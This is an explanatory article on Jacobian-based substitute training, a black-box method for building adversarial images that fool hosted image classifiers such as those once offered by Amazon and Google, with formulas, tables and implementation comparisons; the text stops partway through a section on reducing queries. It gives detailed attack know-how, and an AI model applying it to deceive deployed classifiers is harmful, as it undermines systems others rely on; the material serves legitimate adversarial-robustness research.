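# Jacobian-based substitute training against black-box image classification services

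## Hosted image classifiers and the images that fool them

Jacobian-based substitute training is a method for fooling an image classifier whose internals the attacker cannot see. The attacker sends pictures to this classifier, called the oracle, and trains a local model, called the substitute, on the pictures and the labels that come back. Because the attacker can see the substitute's internals, they can calculate which small changes to a picture will make the substitute misclassify it, and the same changed picture often fools the oracle too. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* and tested it on classifiers hosted by MetaMind (a company offering deep learning over the internet), Amazon and Google.

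### Labels, gradients and the Jacobian

A classifier is a function F that takes an input and returns one score for each of a fixed set of classes. In most of the experiments the input is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it amounts to a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. There are ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, and the ten scores are probabilities that sum to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability:

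label(x) = arg maxⱼ Fⱼ(x)

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the output vector for one test image as 0.99 for 7 and, after rounding, zero everywhere else. A vector with 0.40 for 7 and 0.35 for 1 would produce the same label, so someone who receives only the label cannot tell the two apart.

Most of the classifiers here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in successive layers. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. It uses the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, to find which way to change each one. We can also keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input image. This gradient has one entry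 per pixel, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter.

Taking that gradient for every class score gives a table, the Jacobian:

J(x) = [∂Fⱼ(x)/∂xᵢ], with one row for each class j and one column for each pixel i

For a digit classifier, the table holds 10 × 784 = 7,840 numbers. Each column sums to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so if changing a pixel raises the probability of 7, it must lower the other probabilities by the same total.

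The 2015 paper illustrates how the Jacobian is useful with a toy network that has two inputs and one output. The researchers trained it to compute logical AND, so it should output 1 only when both inputs round to 1. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), and the derivative with respect to the second input spikes between those points. Where either input is close to 0, the derivative is small, so a small change there has almost no effect on the output. An attacker who can compute the Jacobian can therefore tell which inputs to change and which starting points are worth attacking.

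### Adversarial images and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still reads it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a chosen wrong class. For every picture they tried, on three families of network, they found a change that was hard to see. Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Battista Biggio's group had published gradient-based attacks slightly earlier. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, with or without a small alteration. The 2016 attack papers use the older, narrower definition.

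The optimisation was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓ c(F, x, y))

Here c is the cost, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ c is the gradient of the cost with respect to each pixel. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by ε, the perturbation size, in whichever direction raises the cost. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 moves them by a quarter of the range. Pixels that would leave the range stop at 0 or 1.

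A made-up classifier with two classes and three-pixel images shows the arithmetic. Let its weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5), and let it assign the correct class the probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the image x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the sum w·x is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67, so the classifier labels the image correctly. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, the gradient with respect to x is −(1 − 0.67)·w, or about (−0.66, 0.33, −0.17). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1), so moving each pixel by ε = 0.25 in the direction of its sign gives the new image (0.25, 0.75, 0.15). The sum falls to −0.175 and the probability to 0.46, so the classifier now picks the wrong class.

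With only three pixels, ε has to be large to flip the label. The drop in the sum is ε times the total of the weights' absolute values, so for a fixed ε it grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels whose weights average only 0.1 in absolute value, an ε of 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.78, which is enough to flip the same label. This changes each pixel by less than three grey levels in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model of this kind on telling 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the adversarial images at ε = 0.25.

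For a model like that, the one-step recipe gives the most damaging change possible at a given ε. For a deep network it only approximates that change, though often well enough. On MNIST, again at ε = 0.25, one neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial images. People can still read the altered digits easily, even though ε is a quarter of the pixel range, because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a sample photograph.

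Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly around each image. The recipe works whatever the reason, but this explanation has not held up well. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one.

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the cost, while the substitute's training queries come from a row of the Jacobian. Code should keep the two gradients separate. With the logarithmic cost above, they have opposite signs for the same class, since raising the cost lowers that class's probability.

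### Transfer rate and agreement

An adversarial image made on one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues published the first table of this effect. Images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units raised the error of a network with layers of 100 units to 20.3%, but in the opposite direction the figure was 6.6%. Between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights, the rates were 87.1% one way and 11.7% the other, and the higher rate went with the larger changes to the images. Random noise caused no errors on the two networks, even at a greater average size than the networks' adversarial changes. The effect therefore has little to do with noise as such, but its strength depends on the pair of models, the direction of transfer and the size of the changes, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without those details.

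Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, wrote the idea down formally. For a source model f, a victim f′ and a set of images X, they count the images for which

f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δ)

where δ is the change that the attacker computed on f alone. In the attack itself f is the substitute and f′ the oracle, and the reported transfer rate is the share of adversarial images made on the substitute that the oracle misclassifies. This is not quite the same quantity. The formula counts labels that change, whereas a misclassification rate can also include images that the oracle got wrong before anyone touched them. An oracle with 92% accuracy starts at about 8%. The gap matters little when the transfer rate is 90% and a good deal when it is 15%. The papers also report a success rate, which is the share of adversarial images that fool the substitute itself and which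 says nothing directly about the oracle.

Agreement is the share of unaltered test images on which the substitute and the oracle give the same label. It differs from accuracy because two models that both label a 4 as a 9 agree on that image but are both wrong. Accuracy still limits agreement. If the oracle is right on 95% of the test images and the substitute on 81%, agreement must lie between 76% and 86%.

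### Classifiers for hire in 2016

By 2016 a company could rent a classifier. The customer uploaded labelled examples, the provider trained a model on its own machines, and the customer then sent in new inputs and received predictions. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow uploaded the MNIST digits to Amazon Machine Learning as a table, specified that the task had several classes, kept the default settings, and had a working model within minutes. Amazon allowed a few adjustments, such as the maximum size of the model and the number of training passes. Google's Cloud Prediction API let them specify only that there were several classes and which column of the table held the labels.

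Customers of Amazon and Google could query the models they trained but not download them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) lists both services as black-box only, and calls a model white-box if users may download it. Google did not disclose which training algorithm it used. Google also let customers charge other people for access to their models, at a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, which gave owners a commercial reason to keep a model's internals private. According to AWS's *Requesting Real-time Predictions*, a query is a single call to the service that returns its answer immediately. Amazon has since closed the service to new users, so they cannot set up the same target.

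The researchers attacked models in their own accounts. They had uploaded the training data themselves but ran the attacks as if they had never seen it. An "attack on Google" in this literature therefore means an attack on a digit classifier that Google's software trained for a customer, not on a classifier in one of Google's own products. The researchers told all three companies about the results.

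### What earlier attacks needed

Szegedy's search and the fast gradient sign method both use the classifier's gradient, and computing it requires the classifier's architecture and weights. The 2015 Jacobian method required them too. An attacker without them could collect a separate labelled training set, train a model on it and hope that adversarial images made for that model would also fool the target, but for the classifiers in question this required tens of thousands of labelled examples.

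Papernot and colleagues list the drawbacks of other attacks on unseen classifiers. Xu's group used a genetic algorithm to alter malware files until a detector classified them as benign. The algorithm needed the detector's probabilities, which an operator can hide, and took six days to produce 500 successful variants. Šrndić's group trained a substitute, but used labelled data and knew which hand-built features the target used. Tramèr's group aimed instead to recover a model's exact parameters, and used 108,200 queries on a small network with 2,225 parameters.

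The 2015 work had already ranked attackers by what they know and included an "oracle" attacker, who can obtain the classifier's output for any chosen input, much as a codebreaker in a chosen-plaintext attack can have any message encrypted. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Z. Berkay Celik at Pennsylvania State University, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, Somesh Jha at the University of Wisconsin and Ananthram Swami at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the 2016 method to show that this attacker could succeed in practice. Their attacker could request labels and had a seed set of about a hundred images, but had no knowledge of the model's internals and no large labelled training set.

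"Black box" can mean several levels of access, and Goodfellow has since complained that papers use the term inconsistently. He also separates two kinds of transfer attack. In the first, attackers train a model on their own data and rely partly on luck, because their model isn't trained to match the target. In the second, which includes the 2016 method, they train a model to copy the target's answers and can improve the copy by making more queries.

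### Two papers and one goal

The method first appeared in a February 2016 preprint, which dealt with oracles that were deep neural networks. Its remote target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, which mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images after 6,400 queries. In the transferability paper of May 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested whether the attack depended on deep networks, and measured transfer among five types of classifier. Adversarial images made on logistic regression, the many-class relative of the three-pixel model above, fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Images made on other types of classifier fooled the deep network least often, at most 38.27% of the time. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also trained substitutes by logistic regression, introduced ways to save queries, and attacked classifiers hosted by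 Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images after 800 queries each.

Later versions of the February paper added this material. The final version, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, appeared in April 2017 at ASIA CCS, a computer security conference, and contains all three attacks. The Amazon and Google figures in the two papers are identical because they come from the same experiments, so they count as evidence only once.

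The goal is the same throughout. Write O(x) for the label that the oracle returns for image x. The attacker wants the smallest change δ such that

O(x + δ) ≠ O(x)

No formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's label, and an attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the oracle's gradient. In practice, the attacker fixes ε, applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and checks whether the oracle's label changes. A judgement about whether people can still read the image at that ε replaces the requirement that the perturbation be the smallest possible.

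The headline rates count any wrong label as a success, so an altered 3 succeeds if the oracle labels it as any of the other nine digits. The 2015 paper also describes harder goals, such as getting a particular 3 classified specifically as an 8. For some purposes, only the harder goal is useful. In Goodfellow's example of a face recognition system at the door of a secure building, an intruder gains nothing by being mistaken for a random stranger and has to be mistaken for someone with access.

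## Training a substitute from the service's labels

The attacker trains the substitute first and makes adversarial images only at the end, with the fast gradient sign method. Training is the harder part, and Papernot and colleagues name two problems with it. The attacker has to choose an architecture for the substitute without knowing the oracle's, and has to make few queries. The substitute needs to copy the oracle's decision boundaries but does not need to be an especially accurate classifier. These boundaries are the places in the space of images where the label changes from one class to another, and an adversarial image works by crossing one.

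### The training loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the seed set S0. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit will do. They should look like the oracle's usual inputs but need not come from its training data, and digits that the researchers drew by hand also worked.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute F, which means the number, type and size of its layers.
3. Ask the oracle O for the label O(x) of every image x that does not have one yet.
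4. Train F from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Use F's Jacobian to make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

One pass through steps 3 to 5 is an augmentation round. The papers call it a "substitute training epoch", but each round contains several ordinary epochs, which are single passes over the training images. Against MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues ran six rounds of ten epochs each, with a learning rate (the scale of each weight change) of 0.01 and a momentum (the share of the previous change that carries over into the next) of 0.9. In their local experiments they used five epochs per round.

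So little training on a hundred or so images leaves the early substitutes weak. In one local test, a substitute with the oracle's own architecture classified 30.50% of MNIST test images correctly after two rounds and 82.81% after six. The attacker therefore chooses the first new queries using a poor classifier's gradients and relies on later rounds to correct the directions. Extra rounds eventually stop helping. In the same series of tests, running more rounds raised the transfer rate by 3 to 9 points at perturbation sizes up to 0.3, and lowered it by less than a point at 0.4 and above.

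Step 5 requires the substitute's Jacobian, so the substitute F must be a differentiable function of the pixels. The attacker needs only labels from the oracle, so the oracle can be a model with no useful gradient, such as a decision tree.

The algorithm as printed ends with the augmentation in step 5, so the last batch of new images is never labeled or used in training. The published implementations discussed below all skip that final augmentation.

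### Random images as queries

An attacker with unlimited queries could label every possible image and would not need a substitute, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels. Papernot and colleagues tried labelling a random sample of Gaussian noise, whose values are drawn from a bell curve, but the substitutes did not learn. The researchers think this is because noise does not represent the inputs the oracle handles. A digit classifier has to give one of ten labels to any image, including static, but its labels for static provide very little information about the boundary between 4s and 9s.

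Random queries also failed to produce a good substitute in a much larger experiment in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on copying models through their query interfaces and detecting the attempt. The experiment used 102,400 queries, full probabilities and a method from Tramèr's group, which uses a quarter of its queries on uniformly random images and the rest on points between them, close to the substitute's boundary. The resulting substitute copied the oracle well in a region that contains no digits. It agreed with the oracle on fresh random images better than any other substitute they trained, but its agreement on the MNIST test digits, a score averaged over the ten classes, was 6.3%.

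Real seeds matter, but so does how the attacker modifies them. Juuti and colleagues also started from 100 real digits and made new queries by randomly brightening or darkening them, without using a gradient. After 102,400 queries, the substitute agreed with the oracle on about 89% of the test digits, compared with 96% when queries followed the substitute's gradient. The transfer rate was 27%, compared with 77%, so a substitute can agree with the oracle on most digits and still produce adversarial images that usually fail to transfer.

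This comparison slightly overstates the gradient's advantage, because changing a digit's brightness is a crude kind of randomness. A stricter control would change every pixel of a real digit by the same fixed amount, making each one brighter or darker at random.

### The augmentation rule

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation makes the new images with this rule:

S(ρ+1) = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S(ρ) } ∪ S(ρ)

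S(ρ) is the collection of images at round ρ, and x is an image in it. O(x) is the label the oracle gave x. J_F(x) is the substitute's Jacobian at x, and the square brackets select its row for the oracle's label. This row contains 784 derivatives of the substitute's probability for that label, one per pixel. sgn keeps only their signs, and the step size λ, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments, is how far each pixel moves. The union ∪ keeps the old images alongside the new ones, so the collection doubles every round.

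The service's label for an image determines which row of the substitute's Jacobian the attacker uses. When the service and the substitute disagree about the image, the attacker follows the gradient of a class that the substitute does not rank first.

The first preprint uses ε for the step size, with a subscript for the round, while the final version uses λ for the step size and ε for the perturbation size. The attacker applies ε once to each image, but steps of λ accumulate. After five augmentations at λ = 0.1, a pixel can differ from its value in the seed by 0.5, which is more than the ε of 0.3 used in the adversarial images for the Amazon and Google models.

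Papernot and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the attacker needs more labelled points to capture how the oracle's output varies in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, and so should query along those directions first.

### Which way the step goes

As a small example, suppose the substitute is a logistic regression that sorts two-pixel images into two classes, with weights (2, −1). Its probability for class A is σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ is the same function as in the earlier three-pixel example. Its boundary, where this probability is 0.5, is the line 2x₁ = x₂.

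For the image (0.4, 0.6), the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the probability of A is 0.55. Suppose the oracle labels this image A as well. The Jacobian row for A is 0.55 × 0.45 × (2, −1), or about (0.50, −0.25), and its signs are (+1, −1).

With λ = 0.1, the printed rule adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The new image is (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If the attacker subtracts the step instead, the new image is (0.3, 0.7), the sum is −0.1 and the probability of A falls to 0.475, so the substitute now labels the image B.

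| Step | New image | Probability of A | Substitute's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.55 | A |
| plus (rule as printed) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | A |
| minus | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.475 | B |

The rule as printed therefore moves the image away from the substitute's boundary, deeper into the class that the oracle has just named. This isn't a quirk of the chosen weights. If gᵢ are the derivatives in the selected row, a small step changes the class's probability by about

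λ · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

and this can't be negative. For a network with 784 pixels, a step of 0.1 is not small, so the probability may occasionally drop all the same, but the rule is aiming upwards.

Juuti and colleagues describe the same step differently. Their attacker adds λ times the sign of the gradient of the loss for the oracle's label, which they call identical to the fast gradient sign method. Raising the loss for A lowers the probability of A, so in the example their step gives (0.3, 0.7), which is towards the boundary. Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, also write that the original method steps towards the boundary, though without necessarily crossing it. But the formula they print adds the sign of the gradient of the network's prediction, which, taken literally, points away from the boundary.

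Two algorithms in the literature share one name and differ by a minus sign. The sensitivity argument supports both equally, because an image is equally sensitive to changes in either direction along the line. The argument for the minus sign is that a query near the boundary is informative whichever label the oracle returns. If the oracle labels the image (0.3, 0.7) as A, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place and the next round of training will shift it. If the oracle labels it B, the attacker has located the boundary between two images that are close together. With the plus sign, the oracle will usually repeat its earlier label, and the attacker learns something only when the oracle has a boundary where the substitute has none.

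Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds improved the substitute's agreement with the oracle, which suggests that the plus direction also yields useful points. They suggest a more mundane cause, which is that after several steps in the same direction many pixels have left the permitted range and must be clipped to its edge.

### What published code does

*Adversarial Box*, Wang and Ding's PyTorch library of attacks, includes the full augmentation function. For each image, the function computes the gradient of every class score, selects the one for the oracle's label, and adds λ times its sign to the image. Wang and Ding seem to have had doubts about this plus step, since its line of code ends in a comment of three question marks.

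Their function takes the gradient of raw class scores, which a network's last layer, softmax, normally converts into probabilities that sum to 1. A step that raises the raw score for A can raise another class's score even more, which lowers the probability of A. The plus step would be exactly the fast gradient sign method in reverse if the function used probabilities, but with raw scores the match is only approximate.

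Wintel, Christ and Brenner (2020), in *Black-Box Attacks*, a tutorial with code, repeated the attack on an MNIST oracle with 99.12% test accuracy. Their code uses the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities and adds the step, but it reverses the sign of λ partway through. Going by their loop, three of the five augmentations go in the plus direction and two in the minus direction. With 4,800 labels and a perturbation size of 0.4, the oracle misclassified 71% of the adversarial images. They also tried reversing the sign every two or every three rounds and saw no real difference, but they give no figures. Their text lists λ as 0.01, but the call that produces the result passes 0.1.

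The script *mnist_blackbox.py* in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, computes the gradients of a softmax substitute's class probabilities, not of its loss. It passes them to a separate library function that takes the augmentation step.

The published functions that show the step thus follow the printed rule, not the loss-gradient description. If Juuti and colleagues ran the step they describe, their reported figures for the original attack come from the minus version. Anyone reproducing the method can check their code by comparing the substitute's probability for the oracle's label before and after the step. Under the printed rule, this probability should rise for most images.

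The implementations differ in other ways that can move the results:

| | Seeds | First labels for the seeds | Weights at the start of each round | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, local tests | 150 MNIST test images | oracle's | fresh | nine designs |
| Wang and Ding | 150 MNIST training images | true digits | carried over | fully connected |
| Wintel and colleagues | 15 MNIST test images per digit | oracle's | fresh | convolutional |
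| CleverHans | first 150 MNIST test images | true digits | carried over | fully connected |

Using the true digits as the seeds' first labels departs from label-only access. This hardly matters with an oracle that is 99% accurate, but one that is 92% accurate, like the model on Amazon, would label about 12 of 150 seeds differently. Wang and Ding's code relabels the whole collection every round, so the oracle's labels replace the true digits in the next round. Repeating earlier requests nearly doubles the total and adds no information, since a fixed oracle returns the same labels. Their seeds also come from the training set, although a comment in the code refers to test data, so the oracle was probably trained on them.

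Augmentation can also push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and Ding do not clip the values after each step, so after five augmentations a pixel can reach −0.5 or 1.5. Their oracle is a local network that accepts any number, but a hosted service that takes image files could not label such an image. Wintel and colleagues send image files, so their code clips out-of-range values to 0 or 1 and quantizes every value to one of 256 grey levels. It then trains the substitute on the converted images, which are the ones the oracle labelled.

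### Choosing the architecture

The attacker knows that the inputs are images and the outputs are class labels, which narrows the choice of architecture for the substitute. The standard design for images is a convolutional network. Its first layers slide small filters across the picture, so they respond to a stroke wherever it appears. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input.

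Papernot and colleagues measured how much the substitute's design matters by training nine substitutes against one local MNIST oracle, which had design A. Each substitute started from 150 test images and went through six rounds with λ = 0.1. The adversarial images had a perturbation size of 0.4. All nine networks end in a ten-output softmax layer, which the table omits.

| Design | Convolutional filters, by layer | Fully connected units, by layer | Accuracy after six rounds | Transfer rate |
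|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same as oracle) | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| L | 32 | 1000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| K | none | 1000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | none | 1000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |

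The researchers' conclusion that the choice of architecture has a "limited impact" on transfer is fair for the five convolutional designs that differ from the oracle, but hard to defend across the whole table. Those five have rates between 61% and 66%, even though one has no fully connected layers before the output and another uses a different activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Copying the oracle's design exactly gave a rate about 10 points higher than the next best substitute, but a real attacker would match the design only by luck. Removing the convolutional layers made a much larger difference. The three designs without them reached between 43% and 54%, which the researchers themselves single out as the largest drop.

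They support the phrase with a second measurement, increasing the perturbation size until the transfer rate levelled off. The designs other than A levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%, a narrow range. They also write that going above 0.4 brings little improvement. These statements are hard to reconcile with the table, where design I stood at 43.48% at 0.4. To reach even the bottom of that range, it must have gained almost 29 points from larger perturbations. The gaps between architectures may well close at large perturbation sizes, but the altered digits also become hard for people to read.

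The six most accurate substitutes also have the six highest transfer rates, although the two rankings differ within the top six and within the bottom three. Accuracy after two rounds does not predict transfer rate. Design A was the least accurate of the nine at that stage.

In a broader test, Juuti and colleagues built five MNIST classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a network with three convolutional layers, and used each as the oracle against each as the substitute, for seven rounds. They made adversarial images with an iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient before each, and limited the total change to 64/255, about 0.25. Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 19 transferred worse than the matched pair, often by more than half. For example, against an oracle with one hidden layer and no convolutions, a substitute with two convolutional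 layers had a transfer rate 75.5% lower, in relative terms, than one with the oracle's design. Extra complexity in the substitute improved agreement, which fell mainly when the substitute was simpler than the oracle, but did not improve transfer.

Juuti and colleagues' results contrast sharply with the finding of "limited impact", but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Juuti and colleagues used a smaller perturbation, which makes transfer more fragile, and varied the oracle as well as the substitute. A convolutional substitute is still the sensible first choice against an image classifier of unknown design, though its adversarial examples could transfer slightly or much less well than those from a matched design. The CleverHans script and the one by Wang and Ding both use fully connected substitutes, so a low transfer rate from either is weak evidence of how well the method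 can perform.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that the attacker could train several substitutes and keep the most successful. This requires more queries, because each substitute has its own gradients and so generates its own new images for the oracle to label. The attacker also has to send adversarial images to the oracle to find out which substitute is best.

### Choosing the step size

Papernot and colleagues also varied λ, with design A as the substitute. Changing it from 0.1 altered the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3%. Larger steps made training less stable between rounds and smaller ones slowed it down. The transfer rate was much more sensitive:

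| Step size λ | Transfer rate at ε = 0.25 | Transfer rate at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.35% | 85.22% |
| 0.3 | 10.82% | 82.07% |

Tripling the step size λ halved the transfer rate at the smaller perturbation size and lowered it by about three percentage points at the larger one. An attacker who tuned λ by watching the substitute's accuracy would have missed this effect. The table also shows that the transfer rate depends heavily on ε. Even with the better step size and a substitute of the same design as the oracle, fewer than a quarter of the adversarial images transferred at ε = 0.25.

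Juuti and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where large values of λ improved both agreement and transfer. The direction of the step might explain part of the difference. A long step towards the boundary is more likely to cross it, while a long step away from it only produces a more distorted example of a class that the substitute already recognises. This remains a guess, because the two groups also trained their substitutes very differently, and Juuti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs.

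In the two-pixel example, the sum starts at 0.2 and a minus step of λ lowers it by λ × (2 + 1), so λ has to exceed 0.067 for the step to cross the boundary. An image further from the boundary needs a longer step, so no single λ suits every image. Li and colleagues therefore kept the training loop but replaced the fixed step with attacks that adapt to each image. One, DeepFool, estimates the distance to the nearest boundary and moves about that far. Another, the Carlini and Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

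Against an MNIST oracle with 99.24% accuracy, the methods were about equal at 400 queries, where the oracle's accuracy on the adversarial images had fallen to between 21% and 24% for all three. After that the adaptive methods pulled ahead:

| Queries | Measure | Fixed step (λ = 0.2) | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Agreement | 78.7% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| 1,600 | Oracle's accuracy on adversarial images | 22.5% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
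| 6,400 | Agreement | 86.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| 6,400 | Oracle's accuracy on adversarial images | 12.9% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

These figures are averages over ten runs. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to queries that reliably cross the substitute's boundary, while a fixed step may stop short of it. The benefit on MNIST is moderate and shrinks considerably as the number of queries grows. By 25,600 queries, the oracle's accuracy was about 6% in every case. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepFool gave the stronger attack with the same number of queries, even though the fixed step gave higher agreement.

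### Synthetic points that pile up

The rule doubles the number of images in each round, but some of the added images may duplicate earlier ones. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the attacker uses the minus step, that the oracle's boundary coincides with the substitute's, and that retraining doesn't change the signs of the weights. The image (0.4, 0.6) produces (0.3, 0.7), which the oracle labels B. In the next round the attacker uses the Jacobian row for B, whose signs are reversed, so the minus step from (0.3, 0.7) returns to (0.4, 0.6). Starting from this one image, six augmentations produce a collection of 64 entries with only two distinct images.

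The plus step does somewhat better under the same assumptions. It moves in a line from (0.4, 0.6) to (1.0, 0.0), where another step would leave the permitted range, so the 64 entries cover seven distinct images.

In a real network, retraining changes some of the signs and the copies are not exact. Juuti and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network on two-dimensional points from three classes and following the synthetic points for six successive steps. With the minus step, which moves toward the nearest other class every time, the points began to overlap and added nothing new after the first step. They say this happens when the substitute changes too little between rounds. The overlap should be smaller when training restarts from fresh weights, as Papernot and colleagues do, than when the weights are carried over, as in two of the implementations above, but none of these sources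 compares the two.

There is indirect evidence that the same thing happens with digits. Juuti and colleagues measured how often the substitute and the oracle gave the same label to uniformly random images. Agreement began at about 10%, which is chance, and rose until the sixth round, at 6,400 images. It did not change over another four rounds, which brought the total to 102,400 images. The researchers suspect that the synthetic images had stopped covering new parts of the input space.

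Their remedy is to aim each step at a randomly chosen class. For an image that the oracle labels 3, the attacker might pick 8 and move the image in the direction that lowers the loss for 8, then pick a different class for the next copy. With ten classes, each image has nine such directions, while the original rule gives one. They combine this with the iterative version of the step, in which the total change can differ between pixels.

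The table gives their results on MNIST after 102,400 queries, with 100 seeds in each case. In the last column, an adversarial image counts as a success only if the oracle assigns it one particular wrong class.

| Way of making queries | Agreement | Transfer rate, any wrong class | Transfer rate, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original step | 96.0% | 77.0% | 28.3% |
| Original step, iterative | 95.9% | 68.4% | 27.7% |
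| Random target class, iterative | 96.7% | 82.6% | 32.6% |

Making the step iterative without the random targets lowered the ordinary transfer rate, so the gain comes from combining the two. The gain is only 5.6 points, less than the standard deviation of about 7 points that Juuti and colleagues report for the same kind of transfer rate in repeated runs of the original attack. On traffic signs, the randomly targeted version helped more, raising agreement by 11 points and transfer to a chosen class by 17 points.

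The randomly targeted attack also quadrupled the collection in every round, so it reached 102,400 images in five rounds, whereas doubling takes ten. It therefore trained the substitute half as many times to collect the same number of labels, which may explain some of the difference between the rows.

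## Counting and reducing the queries

The query budget of the plain method depends on two numbers, the size of the seed set and the number of augmentations. The attacker first requests n labels for the seeds. The first augmentation adds n new images, the second 2n and the third 4n, so after ρ augmentations the attacker has requested

n + n + 2n + 4n + … + n × 2^(ρ−1) = n × 2^ρ

labels. With 100 seeds this comes to 800 labels after three augmentations, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. The last augmentation always accounts for half the total, so stopping one round earlier halves the budget. The seeds matter in proportion, and starting with 150 instead of 100 makes every total half as large again.

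The formula holds only if the attacker requests a label for each image once. A script that requests labels for the whole collection in every round would send 12,700 queries over six augmentations instead of 6,400.

### Reversing the step

In May 2016 Papernot and colleagues added two refinements, one to make the substitute a better copy and one to save labels. The first reverses the direction of the augmentation step every τ rounds:

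λ(ρ) = λ × (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋

The brackets mean that ρ/τ is rounded down. With τ = 3, the value used in the experiments, the attacker adds the step in rounds 0 to 2, subtracts it in rounds 3 to 5 and adds it again in rounds 6 to 8. Alternating the sign changes which images the attacker sends but not how many.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, six plus steps gave seven distinct images, all of which the oracle would label A. Under the same assumptions, reversing direction after three plus steps and taking three minus steps produces only five distinct images, from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), but one of them lies across the boundary and is labelled B. Only the alternating run therefore locates the boundary. The reversal may also help by keeping more pixels in range, but Papernot and colleagues report no experiment that separates the two effects.

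Papernot and colleagues set τ to the number of rounds after which augmentation stops improving the substitute much, and suggest a grid search (trying several values and keeping the best) as an alternative. Against a real service, both options use up labels because the attacker has to compare the substitute with the oracle to measure improvement. They also tried shrinking λ over successive rounds, without a substantial gain.

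The augmentation formula and the pseudocode for the second refinement differ on when the sign of λ(ρ) first changes, so an implementation's behavior depends on which one it follows. In the formula, λ(ρ) produces collection ρ + 1, so with τ = 3 the fourth augmentation is the first to subtract. In the pseudocode, λ(ρ) produces collection ρ, so the third is the first to subtract.

### Sampling instead of doubling

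The second refinement stops the doubling. The attacker runs the first σ augmentations as usual. In each later round, they pick κ images at random from the collection and augment only those, so the round costs κ labels however large the collection has become. The total is

n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

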